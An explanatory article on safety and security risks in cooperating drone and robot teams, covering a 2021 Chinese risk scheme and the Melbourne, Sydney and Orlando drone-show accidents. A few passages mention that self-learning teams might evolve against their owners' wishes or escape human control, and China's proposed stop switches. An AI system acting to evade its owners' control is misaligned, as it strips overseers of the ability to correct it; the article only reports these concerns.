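# Security risks in teams of cooperating unmanned vehicles: endogenous and derivative

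## What endogenous and derivative risks are

An unmanned system is a vehicle or robot with no person aboard, steered either by a person at a distance or by its own software. Unmanned systems form a cooperating team when they share information, a plan or a controller to do one task. Examples include the drones in a light show, driverless taxis that depend on one company's control centre, and uncrewed boats that patrol a stretch of water together. A large team of similar machines is usually called a swarm.

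Endogenous risk is the risk that a team leaks data, loses control, makes wrong decisions or cannot finish its task because of weaknesses in its communication, algorithms or structure, whether or not an attacker exploits them. Derivative risk is the risk that a team in use harms people, property or society outside the team, either through a failure or because its owner intends harm. *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies both terms to teams of unmanned systems and proposes countermeasures for each risk.

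### How a team works

The main parts of an unmanned vehicle are easiest to see in a drone. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (Behzadan, 2017) describes a conventional design in which a satellite receiver supplies the drone's position and motion sensors track changes in it. Onboard processors read these and other sensors and continually adjust the drone's electronic and mechanical settings in feedback loops. Separate antennas link the drone to the ground, other drones and satellites. The software also contains failsafes, which are preset actions it takes when it detects a fault, such as hovering during a short one or flying back to base after a lasting one.

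A ground control station is the computer from which operators launch, watch and command the team. In the simplest arrangement, every machine reports to the station and receives its orders from it. The machines can instead exchange readings and planned actions directly, and the software on each one works out its next move from its neighbours' messages. Behzadan noted that drones need these direct links to hold a formation and share out tasks, and that researchers in the field tended to favour decentralised networks, which take little time and money to prepare before a mission. Many teams combine the two arrangements.

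The pattern of links is the team's topology. If all the machines communicate only with the station, a team of 500 drones needs 500 links, and a fault at the station cuts off every drone at once. If each machine communicated directly with every other, a team of *n* would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, or 124,750 for 500 drones. A clustered topology lies in between. Suppose the 500 drones form 25 groups of 20, each with one lead drone. The leads need 475 links to their followers and 300 among themselves, for a total of 775. If a lead drone fails, its 19 followers are cut off until the software appoints a new lead. Engineers use the term *topology switching* for this kind of change during a task.

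The pattern of links changes even when no equipment fails. Drones can move at up to several hundred miles an hour, as Behzadan pointed out, so their neighbours change quickly. A steep climb can also turn an antenna on a drone's underside away from the ground and break the link. The network software has to find new neighbours and routes while the team is moving.

### What a team adds to the risks of one machine

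A team has a safety advantage over a single machine because it can lose a member and carry on. But the links between vehicles that make this possible also bring risks that a single machine does not have. Behzadan observed that joining several subsystems combines their separate weaknesses and may create new ones through their interaction.

Behzadan illustrates this with an example from earlier work on collision avoidance. Two aircraft are on course to collide, and the avoidance system tells the first to descend and the second to climb. Below them, two more aircraft are also on course to collide, and the system tells one of those to climb. The aircraft descending from the first pair and the one climbing from the second are now on course to hit each other, with too little time left for another correction. Each instruction was sensible for the pair that received it, but the new conflict arose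 because no calculation covered all four aircraft.

Cooperation adds other weaknesses. A machine that computes its heading from its neighbours' headings inherits their errors. Team members usually run the same software and operate in the same weather and radio conditions, so a single flaw can disable many of them together (a common-cause failure). A mistake or an intrusion at the ground control station can affect the whole team.

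The number of vehicles also affects the risk to people outside the team. Shi and colleagues argued that teams of drones are cheap and easy to use, hide their users' identities and can injure people over a wide area. They also argued that teams suit organised crime better than a single drone does. Their reasoning is plausible, but they gave no figures to support it.

### Endogenous risk in the 2021 scheme

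Shi and colleagues judged a team's endogenous security by whether the team is stable and reliable, whether communication between its members stays confidential, whether its owner keeps control, and whether it can continue its task after a fault. They sorted the possible weaknesses into communication and interaction, cooperative decision-making, and system architecture.

Communication and interaction covers the messages that members exchange with one another, with their owners and with the objects of their task. An adversary may block, read or alter these messages. Shi and colleagues said that losing control of the machines is often more serious than losing data, because the machines can act in the physical world. As countermeasures, they proposed storage in each machine that outsiders cannot access directly, encryption of data in transit, and two-way authentication using digital certificates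 and keys. The software on a drone then checks that a command comes from headquarters, and the software at headquarters checks that a report comes from a member of the team.

These standard methods work against eavesdroppers and impostors, but they leave other gaps. A certificate establishes who sent a message, but a drone with a broken sensor still has a valid certificate, as does a drone that an enemy has captured along with its keys. Encryption does not help against jamming, in which radio noise drowns out the link. The satellite signals the team uses to find its position come from outside the encrypted network, and Behzadan described them as highly susceptible to spoofing, in which an attacker sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real.

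Shi and colleagues raised two concerns about cooperative decision-making. The first is that an immature algorithm may make wrong decisions, especially when outside events change the team's structure and the software cannot recompute its controls in time. The vehicles then stop coordinating, and the team may fail in its task or lose machines. The second, longer-term concern is that teams that learn and upgrade themselves may develop in a direction their owners did not want. To improve training, the paper proposed that developers study how swarms evolve, design active defences, and add many adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make an algorithm fail. It compared these examples to imaginary enemies.

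Training of this kind generally makes an algorithm more robust against opponents that resemble the imagined ones, but it offers less assurance against opponents nobody imagined. Shi and colleagues cited a 2019 dissertation for the proposal, but its title concerns using swarm-like algorithms to generate adversarial examples, not showing that training on them makes a team of robots safer. They also did not explain how an owner would notice that a team's learning had gone wrong.

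The mechanical side of system architecture requires each machine to have sensors, radios and processors good enough for the task. The network side requires the team to gather and exchange information fast enough, allocate tasks correctly, detect a faulty member and switch topology so that the work continues. Shi and colleagues recommended a clustered topology with several layers. Clustering confines a fault to one part of the team and makes repair quicker, provided that the software detects the fault and the spare machines do not share it. A common-cause failure that stopped every lead drone at once would defeat the design, so their claim that it can "effectively solve" the architecture's security problems is too strong.

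### Derivative risk in the 2021 scheme

Derivative risk is the risk that a team in use poses to people and things outside it. A breakdown, interference or a wrong decision may harm them, and Shi and colleagues thought an owner with bad intentions may cause worse harm. Here too they named three areas: public safety, ethics and military security.

As risks to public safety, they mentioned failed drone displays, traffic jams caused by driverless vehicles, and crime. They called stricter supervision "undoubtedly the most effective solution". Authorities would inspect manufacturers' production lines and algorithms, check who receives the equipment, register private owners under their real names, and give every lawful drone a form of identity certificate. Registration helps the police trace a careless owner. It does much less against someone who builds an unregistered drone from parts, and it cannot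 prevent a software fault in a fleet whose owner is known.

The ethical risks include the accidental wounding or killing of people by military teams, lost jobs, and the possibility that machines with independent thought come into conflict with people or escape their control. Shi and colleagues called this last danger "only a distant assumption" with the technology of 2021. They suggested teaching learning systems cooperation and altruism early on, but did not describe how. Chinese policy experts have since given the subject more weight. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, reported on the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from September 2025. Loss of control comes first among the principles in its appendix on trustworthy AI, and the drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme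 situations. Engineers can test a stop switch without first working out how to teach a machine altruism.

Military security fits the definition of derivative risk least well. Shi and colleagues discussed it in terms of defending China's sovereignty and territory and being able to strike foreign threats. As countermeasures, they proposed giving unmanned teams a larger place in defence strategy, following other countries' weapons closely and taking the lead in research. This approach protects a country against others' teams by building more of its own. The only work they cited on this, a 2020 article by J. Johnson, deals with drone swarms and the danger of escalation in future wars, but they proposed no measures against escalation.

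### The argument about lost jobs

Shi and colleagues argued that unmanned systems do repetitive, regular and programmable work faster, more efficiently and more accurately than people. They thought these systems can replace manual labour and most mental labour, so many workers in manufacturing, farming and medicine will have to change jobs or will lose them. They regarded this as unavoidable and compared it to the Industrial Revolution, which also moved many workers into new occupations. They advised confronting the problem, investing in high technology, new industries and modern services, and encouraging people to move from farming and manufacturing into services.

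The historical comparison supports only part of this. New occupations did appear after earlier waves of machinery, but that alone does not show how long a displaced worker will wait for a new job, or whether the job will go to somebody else. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the forecast. Much service work is mental labour, and if machines can replace most mental labour, moving into services may give workers only a short respite.

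Official language in China about labour has become gloomier. According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2024 version of the Framework mentioned labour only once, in a brief and ambiguous reference to changing "traditional views on employment". In the 2025 version, the drafters wrote that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished" and expected demand for traditional labour to fall significantly.

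Job loss differs from the other risks in the scheme because it results from the team working well. There is no fault to repair, and neither encryption nor a better topology would prevent it. It also hardly depends on cooperation, since a single robot can replace a worker.

### The "four-in-one" programme and the standing of the paper

Besides these countermeasures Shi and colleagues proposed a national programme with four strands, which they called "four-in-one".

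- **Safety and governance.** A special committee would assess and supervise cooperating unmanned systems. A set of indicators would estimate the possible harm, divide risks into levels and attach safety standards to them.
- **Technology.** Research would concentrate on cryptography, adversarial examples, clustered radio networks, federated learning (training a shared model without pooling the raw data) and blockchain (a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed).
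- **Law.** New rules would settle civil and criminal liability, protect privacy and property, and divide responsibility among regulators, developers and users.
- **Social ethics.** Developers would build moral rules into the machines from the start, and policy and law would back these up.

The programme also includes three recommendations: a national platform for testing unmanned systems and training specialists, entry standards and quality inspection for civilian machines, and wider use of unmanned teams in fields such as farming, education and medicine, along with research into the new risks. It is therefore meant to spread the technology as much as to restrain it.

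The paper is a policy analysis. Shi and colleagues ran no experiment or simulation, examined no accident in detail and did not measure how well any countermeasure works, so its value lies in how it organizes the problems. The Chinese original, *多无人系统协同中的人工智能安全探索* (2021), by 施, 王 and colleagues, has 24 references and a note that a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work.

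### One Chinese word and several rival schemes

Some of the difficulty with the two terms comes from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, which in English usually suggests protection from accidents, and security, which suggests protection from deliberate attack. The English version of the 2021 paper uses "Endogenous safety" in the heading and "endogenous security" in the sentence below it. Wu, Wang and Shi, who did not work on that paper, avoid the problem in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* (2026) by writing "security and safety" as a single term, abbreviated SS. Because *anquan* has both meanings, endogenous risk covers programming errors as well as break-ins.

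The Chinese original is also clearer because it includes two phrases that the English translation lacks. In it, 施 and colleagues wrote of *neisheng* (内生, arising within) security "of the system itself" and *yansheng* (衍生, derived) security "towards the outside world".

Other Chinese researchers have divided the subject differently. Binxing Fang, a prominent writer on the subject and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, treats AI security and AI safety as separate topics in the 2025 book *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*. In one of its chapters, *AI Security*, Gu, Wang and colleagues, including Fang, used the term "AI intrinsic security" for weaknesses in an AI system's own data, framework, algorithm, model and operation. This is close to endogenous risk, but the 2021 paper cites no work by Fang, so the similarity does not show that either borrowed from the other. The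 paper does cite a general AI security framework that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology issued in 2020. Shi and colleagues presented their scheme as filling a gap in that framework, which had little detail on teams.

Fang also co-authored *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same Chinese term, *neisheng anquan*, in a narrower sense. In that study, a risk is endogenous if it arises from the model's own mechanisms without outside malice, and an application risk if an outsider deliberately attacks or misuses the model. The study sorted 523 cases into 255 endogenous risks and 268 application risks. Its English abstract translates *anquan* as "safety" in "internal safety" but as "security" in "application security".

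Shi and colleagues would count an attack on a radio link as endogenous because the link is part of the team, but under Jia and colleagues' rule it would be an application risk because an outsider launched it.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework adds a third usage. The first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the first version had two classes, inherent and application risks, and the version of 15 September 2025 added derivative risks. But *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article by Geopolitechs, credits the first version with all three. The article's examples of inherent risks are biased training data and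 vulnerability to adversarial attack. Its examples of application risks are flaws in chips or software, deepfakes and failures of critical infrastructure. Derivative risks are indirect effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and the electricity that data centres consume.

Derivative risk is therefore much narrower in the Framework than in the 2021 paper. Shi and colleagues would count a passer-by's injury from a falling drone as a derivative harm, but in the Framework it would fit more naturally under application risks. Only Shi and colleagues designed their scheme for teams of vehicles, so the other two columns below are extrapolations.

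| Event | Shi and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder takes over a team's radio link | Endogenous; also derivative if outsiders suffer | Application | Inherent or application |
| A software error drops a drone on a passer-by | Endogenous cause, derivative harm | Endogenous | Application |
| A working team replaces warehouse staff | Derivative | No matching class | Derivative |

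The Framework included risk grading, which Shi and colleagues had also proposed. SESEC listed five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it.

### Where was the weakness, and who was harmed?

Jia and colleagues noticed that research on language models takes two approaches to risk. Some researchers trace a risk to its source in data, algorithms or models, while others study the damage it does to fairness, particular groups or culture. The 2021 scheme contains the same split. Endogenous risks are classified by their cause, and derivative risks, as Shi and colleagues defined them, by the people they harm. A classification that takes one label from each approach will put some events in both classes.

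The drone display example comes from Shi and colleagues, who listed display failures caused by outside interference under derivative risk, in the part on public safety. That placement makes sense if the concern is the audience. But interference can stop a display only if the drones depend on a signal that it can disturb and have no adequate substitute. This is a weakness in communication or architecture, which Shi and colleagues treated as endogenous. Their definition of derivative risk allows for the overlap, since they wrote that a failure, interference or a wrong decision may damage the team and *also* harm people outside it.

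Some events are purely endogenous or purely derivative. If a survey team loses contact over empty sea and sinks, the failure is endogenous and need not harm anyone outside the team. A team that carries out its owner's attack exactly as planned may do very great harm to others without any endogenous failure, at least from the owner's point of view.

It is therefore more useful to ask where the weakness was and who was harmed in each case than to choose one label for it. The weakness may lie in a radio link, an algorithm, the topology, a machine's own hardware, an operator's decision or a gap in the law, and sometimes the team had no weakness at all. Those harmed may be the owner, who lost machines or a finished task, a bystander, or a whole group such as displaced workers. Knowing that an attack came from outside does not answer the first question, because an attack on a link succeeds through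 some property of the link. The two answers also call for different countermeasures. Better authentication may keep a display team under its owner's control, but spectators still need enough distance from the flight area in case a motor fails.

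## The Melbourne and Sydney drone shows: many aircraft failing together

Light shows use some of the simplest cooperating teams, and two accidents at Australian shows are useful first cases. On 14 July 2023, 427 of 500 drones ended up in Victoria Harbour at Docklands, Melbourne, before their display had properly begun. On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a show at Cockle Bay in Sydney. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, a government agency independent of the aviation regulator, reconstructed the Melbourne accident almost second by second in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). Nearly all the public information about the cause of the Sydney accident comes from the company that flew the drones.

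### How the Docklands drones flew

The Newton V2.2, made by the Chinese company Damoda, is a four-rotor drone that measures 36 cm across, weighs 725 g and carries a colour-changing lamp. Before a show, the crew uploads a list of waypoints to each drone, which are points in the air that it must reach at set times. After launch, every drone follows its own list. The drones cooperate through the shared plan and the ground control station, a laptop that communicates with the whole team over a Wi-Fi network.

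During a show the drones may pass within about 1.5 m of one another, and they have no sensors for avoiding collisions, so they stay apart only if each is in the right place at the right time. Ordinary satellite positioning is wrong by up to several metres, so the crew sets up a station with its own satellite receiver at a fixed point nearby. Since the station does not move, any movement in its calculated position must be an error, and drones close to it have almost the same error. The station continuously sends them corrections, which reduce the error to centimetres. This method is called real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning. Eight minutes before the Docklands launch, all 500 drones had an accurate RTK fix.

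A drone also needs enough thrust to stay in position. In wind it tilts, so part of its thrust pushes against the moving air and less remains to hold it up. Damoda set a wind speed limit of 8 metres per second (m/s), about 29 km/h, for all its drones.

### From the ground readings to the lost links

The crew measured the wind at ground level with a hand-held meter, which read 14 knots (7 m/s) at 17:50 and 11 to 12 knots over the next few minutes. The ATSB's table of readings also lists a gust of 29 knots (15 m/s) at 17:54, but in the summary of the station's sound recording, the pilot in command mentions gusts of 29 *kilometres per hour* (about 8 m/s) at that point. Even 8 m/s was at the drones' limit. At 17:56 the pilot told the client that the wind was above the limit but was forecast to drop.

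The last wind reading, taken at 18:17, 13 minutes before launch, was again 14 knots. The pilot pointed out that nobody had measured the wind at the height of the show, and the copilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock. The pilot answered "terrified" to the final checklist question, which was about the pilot's confidence.

At 18:30:15 the pilot gave the launch command, and after a ten-second countdown the drones began to rise into ten stacked layers of 50. Fifteen seconds after the first one took off, the station showed 45 drones out of position. Another 78 followed within 30 seconds. The wind around the drones had already passed 8 m/s, and the pilot warned people nearby that drones might fall on them. At 18:31:11 the swarm began to move out over the water. This move was part of the uploaded programme and needed no approval, so the show would continue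 unless the crew stopped it.

Over the next 40 seconds the wind reading rose from 8.3 to 18.5 m/s. Cameras around the harbour recorded drones from the upper layers dropping into the lower ones. At 18:31:43 the pilot ordered the swarm to hold position, but the command failed because the pilot had not selected any drones to receive it. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone still connected to the station. By then autopilots had begun to fail and one drone was flying away. The copilot later switched off that drone's motors on the pilot's order. Between 18:32:30 and 18:32:50 the station lost its links to almost 400 drones. The last working drone landed about ten minutes after launch. Divers recovered 236 of the 427 drones in the water.

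Damoda's engineers found in the flight logs that motors had been at full throttle and drones had pitched at up to 53°. At that angle only about 60% of the thrust acts upwards (cos 53° ≈ 0.6), so the motors must produce roughly 1.7 times the drone's weight to hold its altitude. The drones could not produce that much thrust, so they descended. Damoda had an interest in blaming the weather rather than its product, and the logs came only from drones that had stayed dry. But the wind readings on the station's screen and the camera footage support its conclusion that the wind was to blame, and the ATSB accepted it.

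The ATSB also considered sabotage. False satellite signals would have made the positions on the station's map differ from the camera footage, but the two matched. The recording contained no unexplained commands. An intruder who sent the drones to new positions would probably not have caused position errors, because the drones would have been where they were told to go.

### One condition, hundreds of failures

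Such a loss would be very unlikely if drones failed independently. If each of 500 drones had a 1% chance of failing during a show, the expected loss would be 500 × 0.01 = 5 drones. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, would be √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.2 drones. A loss of more than 15 drones would occur in fewer than one show in 10,000, and a loss of 427 would in practice never occur.

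If the drones instead never fail singly, but some condition brings down the entire fleet in one show in 100, each drone still has a 1% chance of failing in any given show. A reliability figure for a single drone would therefore be the same in both cases, as would the average loss of five drones per show. But the owner will now see many shows without a failure and then lose every drone at once. The standard deviation of the losses per show rises from about 2 drones to about 50.

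| | Separate faults | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given drone fails in a show | 1% | 1% |
| Average loss per show | 5 drones | 5 drones |
| Usual result | About 3 to 7 drones lost | No drones lost |
| Worst plausible result | About 15 drones lost | All 500 lost |

Past success is weak evidence that the second kind of failure won't happen. The Docklands pilot had flown more than 30 shows without incident, and the operator had never cancelled one because of wind. But even if one show in 100 ends in disaster, the chance of 30 clean shows is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. After the accident, the operator's own review listed the pilot's confidence in the fleet among its findings.

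The wind led to a common-cause failure because the drones were identical in design. All 500 had the same motors and the same limit, and they flew into the same air at nearly the same time. Neither spare drones nor a clustered network would have helped, since every drone would still have had the same limit in the same wind.

Collisions added to the losses. A falling drone can hit one below it and make it fail too, even if the second drone was coping with the wind. The ATSB did not estimate how many of the 427 losses came from collisions and how many from the wind alone.

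### Alarms for single drones and a crew with too much to do

The station's software sorted errors by the response each drone needed. Red errors, such as an autopilot failure, required the pilot to act immediately. Orange errors made the drone return automatically. Blue errors, which included position errors, needed monitoring, and the pilot was to intervene only if a drone kept drifting farther from its place. This is reasonable for one drone that strays by a metre. But when 45 drones stray within 15 seconds, separate faults are very unlikely, and a simple count of simultaneous errors could have shown the crew this. The software did have warnings for several drones together, but they covered problems such as a failed upload or a command that had not arrived.

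The software also calculated the wind from the drones' tilt, motor speed and displacement, and displayed the result in the upper right corner of the screen. Damoda had added this display in version 3, which the operator received in April 2023. Nothing flashed or sounded when the wind passed the limit, and neither member of the flight crew knew about the display. Both told investigators that they would have ended the show if they had seen the figure.

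The ATSB did not list the missing alarm as a cause of the accident. It reasoned that an alarm would have had to draw the crew's attention to both the excess wind and an unfamiliar display, and nobody could establish whether it would have. This seems overcautious, since even a crew that didn't know the display could have understood a plain message that the wind was too strong. The bureau did treat the missing alarm as a continuing safety issue, noting that crewed aircraft have a stall warning even though the pilot can already read the airspeed.

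The operator's wind management plan, revised five weeks earlier, allowed the crew to send up a single "weather drone" before launch, which would have been a better way to learn the wind speed. But the operator had only attached the plan to a longer event document, and the crew's checklists did not mention it. The show-day checklist included a wind reading every five minutes "if the pilot has capacity", so the pilot could skip it on the evenings when trouble was most likely.

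The pilot had little attention to spare that evening. A boat's mast blocked the planned route, and moving the show took 18 of the last 30 minutes, although someone familiar with the procedure could have done it in about five. The pilot had to phone a colleague for help, and the colleague called back eight minutes late. The copilot had flown only one show in the previous six months, so the pilot took over some of the copilot's duties, including dealing with the client.

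There was also pressure to go ahead. The port authority had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes and, according to the operator, had refused a later slot. The new chief executive had travelled to see the show. The copilot, who repeatedly called the conditions suitable, was the chief remote pilot and so outranked the pilot in command within the company. In the ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), chief commissioner Angus Mitchell stressed that workload and pressure can affect drone operations as much as flights with people aboard.

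### Sydney: a change in the radio environment

The Sydney drones were flying in Star-Bound, a show at the Vivid Sydney festival. The NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay* had announced 22 performances by 1,000 drones over 11 nights. On the evening of 25 May, some drones left a double-helix formation and fell. Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* reports that 83 landed in the harbour and six on the ground or on structures, including a bridge. The organisers replaced the remaining performances with fireworks.

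Skymagic, the operator, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" that had made the drones' positions less accurate, according to SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. Some drones then made failsafe landings. Others reached the geofence, the programmed boundary of the flight area, and shut down their motors. Skymagic said the problem had not appeared in testing, in rehearsal or in the checks immediately before take-off. It later spoke of outside interference. Nelson (2026), in *Earth-Bound*, reported that the company's head of operations, Dyfan Rhys, said early indications showed no foul play but that the company was still investigating all possibilities.

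The account is technically plausible. Drones in such a show can depend on radio for satellite signals, corrections from the fixed receiver, and commands from the ground. Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out. Losing only the correction could ruin a formation, because a drone's position error could grow from centimetres to metres, and the planned spacing at Docklands was 1.5 m. Skymagic has not disclosed which signal failed, what interfered with it, or why more than 900 other drones stayed in the air.

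The failures must have been linked, whether by a shared condition, a chain of collisions or both. If each of 1,000 drones had an independent 1% chance of failure, about ten would be lost, and a loss of 89 would be next to impossible.

When the ATSB opened its investigation, AO-2026-080, it expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026. No report appears to have come out by November. The investigation's page lists "datalink" among the accident's categories, but this does not confirm Skymagic's explanation, since the bureau put Docklands in the same category and found that wind was the cause there.

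People also disagree about how much danger the public was in. Skymagic maintained that no drone left the safety boundary, and a festival spokesperson knew of none that had landed outside the exclusion zone, the area kept clear of spectators. A witness told the broadcaster ABC that drones had smashed onto a concrete marina and that one fell within metres of the witness's group. Both accounts could be true if the group was standing close to the edge of the zone. In that case, investigators would need to determine whether the zone was large enough.

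### What a failsafe does when hundreds of drones trigger it

A failsafe designed for one faulty drone usually relies on everything around that drone being normal, which is no longer true in a common-cause failure. The Docklands drones had several fallback actions, some automatic and some controlled by the pilot, and each depended on something that such a failure could take away.

| Action | What the drone needs | Difficulty when hundreds do it together |
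|---|---|---|
| Hold position | An accurate position and spare thrust | In strong wind the whole group sinks or drifts |
| Return to launch | An accurate position and a clear route | Routes cross, and drones without collision sensors hit each other |
| Land on the spot | A safe surface below | Over a harbour, every landing destroys a drone |
| Shut down the motors beyond the geofence | Nobody below or downwind | Many drones fall uncontrolled, and the wind carries them |

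The Docklands crew could not safely recall the whole fleet, because sending all the drones home at once was likely to cause many collisions. The ATSB therefore described the return command as suitable only for single drones or small groups. Holding position was the sensible order for the whole swarm, but it required the drones to resist wind that was already overpowering them. Landing early on the launch site might have saved more of them, but the crew had about half a minute to do this between the first errors and the move over the water, and a mass landing in that wind would also have risked collisions.

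The emergency procedure for an autopilot failure also dealt with one drone at a time. The pilot was to order the drone home, fly it by hand if that failed, and put it down in the water as a last resort. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at once and now faced as many as ten, while hundreds of other drones were reporting other errors.

It is less certain that failsafes brought most of the drones down. The ATSB wrote in its summary that failsafe modes led most of them to descend to the water, but in its detailed analysis it found that most were still in hold mode when the station lost contact, and that they sank because they lacked lift. The two statements may refer to different moments. The regulator required a failsafe for a lost data link, which may have taken effect after the links dropped, when the station could no longer record it. But if the drones were already sinking,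 a different failsafe setting would have made little difference by then.

A Docklands drone that crossed the geofence turned back automatically. If it failed to re-enter, its motors stopped, sacrificing the drone to protect people. At least 11 drones crossed the boundary that night. The exclusion zone beyond the geofence has to be wide enough to contain a drone that falls while drifting in the wind. The operator's manual required a width of 70 m for a show at a height of about 120 m, assuming wind no stronger than the drones' limit. The zone at Docklands measured only 47 to 54 m from a jetty open to the public, and the pilot had raised the show to 126 m to clear the mast.

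The ATSB calculated that at twice the wind limit, the zone would have had to be more than 100 m wide. Ignoring air resistance, a drone takes about five seconds to fall from 120 m, so each extra metre per second of sideways speed carries it about 5 m farther. The wind that disabled the drones therefore also made the zone, the last protection for bystanders, less effective. The ATSB could not establish whether any drone left the zone. Nobody was hurt, but a child was hurt at a show in Orlando.

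Interference creates a different problem, because holding position and returning home both depend on accurate positioning. Landing on the spot is then one of the few choices left, and a drone with a poor position fix may drift as it descends. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, argued that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and discuss far less what an aircraft should do after one. They want autonomous aircraft to identify possible landing sites, choose the least risky one and steer there safely. That makes sense for a single air taxi or delivery drone, but in a swarm, identical software could send hundreds of drones to the same site. The drones would have to coordinate their choices, possibly after the radio links had failed.

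### What the operator and the bureau changed

After the Docklands show, the operator, Australian Traffic Network, began requiring two regulator-approved pilots at every show. It added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue, and restricted interruptions to the crew before take-off. It also introduced single-drone test flights to measure the wind in the show area.

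The test flight is the most convincing of these measures because it uses the uniformity that caused the loss. If one drone cannot hold its position at the planned height, the other 499 identical drones probably cannot either, so the operator can find out by risking only one. The ATSB thought it highly likely that a weather drone would have met the same conditions as the swarm, and it closed the issue as adequately addressed. The extra decision points help when the wind rises after the test, provided that the crew has a reliable wind reading and is willing to stop the show even if that disappoints the client.

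The ATSB was less satisfied with the handling of the software. The operator's pilots had studied version 3 more closely and compiled a document of its features, but the operator had no set process for future updates. The ATSB recommended that it create one, so that every pilot understands a change before flying with it. It also recommended that Damoda add an active alarm for excessive wind. Damoda had replied that this was technically possible and under discussion, but had not committed to it by the final report in July 2025.

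These measures might not have prevented the Sydney accident. If Skymagic is right that the radio environment changed after take-off, an earlier test flight would not have revealed the problem. Protection against such a change has to work during the flight, for example through continuous monitoring of the radio bands or a backup positioning method accurate enough for the drones to separate and land.

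### Are wind and interference endogenous risks?

At Docklands the drones performed about as well as their maker had promised, and going down in 18 m/s winds does not make a drone rated for 8 m/s defective. The weakness was in the team's design, because nothing stopped the drones from flying beyond their wind limit. The software measured the wind but did not act on the result, and the programmed move over the water went ahead despite more than 100 position errors. The accident therefore fits the definition of endogenous risk, even though the wind came from outside.

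The crew's decision to launch is harder to classify as endogenous. Shi and colleagues looked for endogenous weaknesses in three areas, and none of them covers an incomplete checklist or a copilot with more authority than the pilot. Yet five of the seven contributing factors in the ATSB's findings concern what the crew did, did not know or was under pressure to do. If people decide when a team flies, a list of endogenous risks that leaves out the operator will miss much of the danger.

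If Skymagic's account is correct, the Sydney accident was also endogenous, because the drones depended on a signal that interference could disrupt. Until the ATSB reports, this classification depends on the account of a company with a commercial interest in the cause being external.

The owners bore most of the damage in both accidents, but spectators lost their show, and some may have been close to falling drones. At Docklands, divers did not find 191 of the drones, each of which had a 300 g lithium battery, so about 57 kg of batteries stayed in the harbour. These derivative harms were small, but the same fleets could have caused far more harm if they had been flying over a crowd instead of water.

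## The Orlando drone show: a fault in the fleet injures a child

Most of the drones that fell in Melbourne and Sydney hit water. On 21 December 2024, drones collided just after take-off at a Christmas show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reports that the blow knocked him unconscious and that he needed open-heart surgery. In ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*, his mother said a blade had cut his mouth and the drone had left an imprint on his chest.

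The accident was caused by a fault in the data that directed the drones' flight, not by wind. An airport two nautical miles away recorded a wind of only 6 knots (3 m/s) shortly afterwards.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, did not travel to the site. Its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* of January 2025 relied largely on information from the pilot and the operator, and highlighted a file of flight paths that the crew had not sent. The final report came out by September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), it gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to centre the show over the launch site.

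### From a wrong centre point to an injury

The operator, a Texas company called Sky Elements, laid out 500 Uvify IFO drones in a grid on a small peninsula in the lake. Each measured 27 cm across and weighed 989 g. The pilot had to enter a centre point and a heading, which determine where the show's shapes appear over the site. The centre point was off by about 5 m and the heading by about 7°.

About five drones also would not accept their launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi, got all 500 drones onto the network about five minutes before the show, and restarted the whole fleet. Two drones still had faults, and the crew removed them. According to the preliminary report, the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths, was never sent. The NTSB did not attribute this to the restart in that report. WDBO adds that an adjustment to the show's centre reached only 498 of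 the 500 drones. If the two that missed it were the two the crew removed, this mismatch did no harm.

Checking the plan on every drone after the restart and before the motors started should have prevented the accident. The remaining drones all showed green on the ground control station, but a drone could evidently show green without having the right flight path. Sky Elements also had no formal process for a second person to verify the centre, heading and geofence.

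The wrong centre point then led the software to assign drones to the wrong paths. A simplified example shows how a small offset can do this. If 20 drones stand 1 m apart in a row, the plan has slipped 5 m along the row, and the software gives each drone the nearest free path, 15 drones get a path meant for a neighbour five places away, which may do little harm. The five at one end have no path nearby, so they get the five left over at the other end and must fly across the whole row. The barrier at this step would have been to compare the drones' measured positions on the ground with the starting points in the plan, and to block the launch if they did not match.

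The layers of drones rose unevenly. As the drones lit up and moved towards their first picture, they changed position and height, and some collided. About 48 came down. The operator recovered about 42, the police recovered one, and five probably sank in the lake. The uneven rise was the last warning before the collisions, and an automatic hold then might have prevented some of them.

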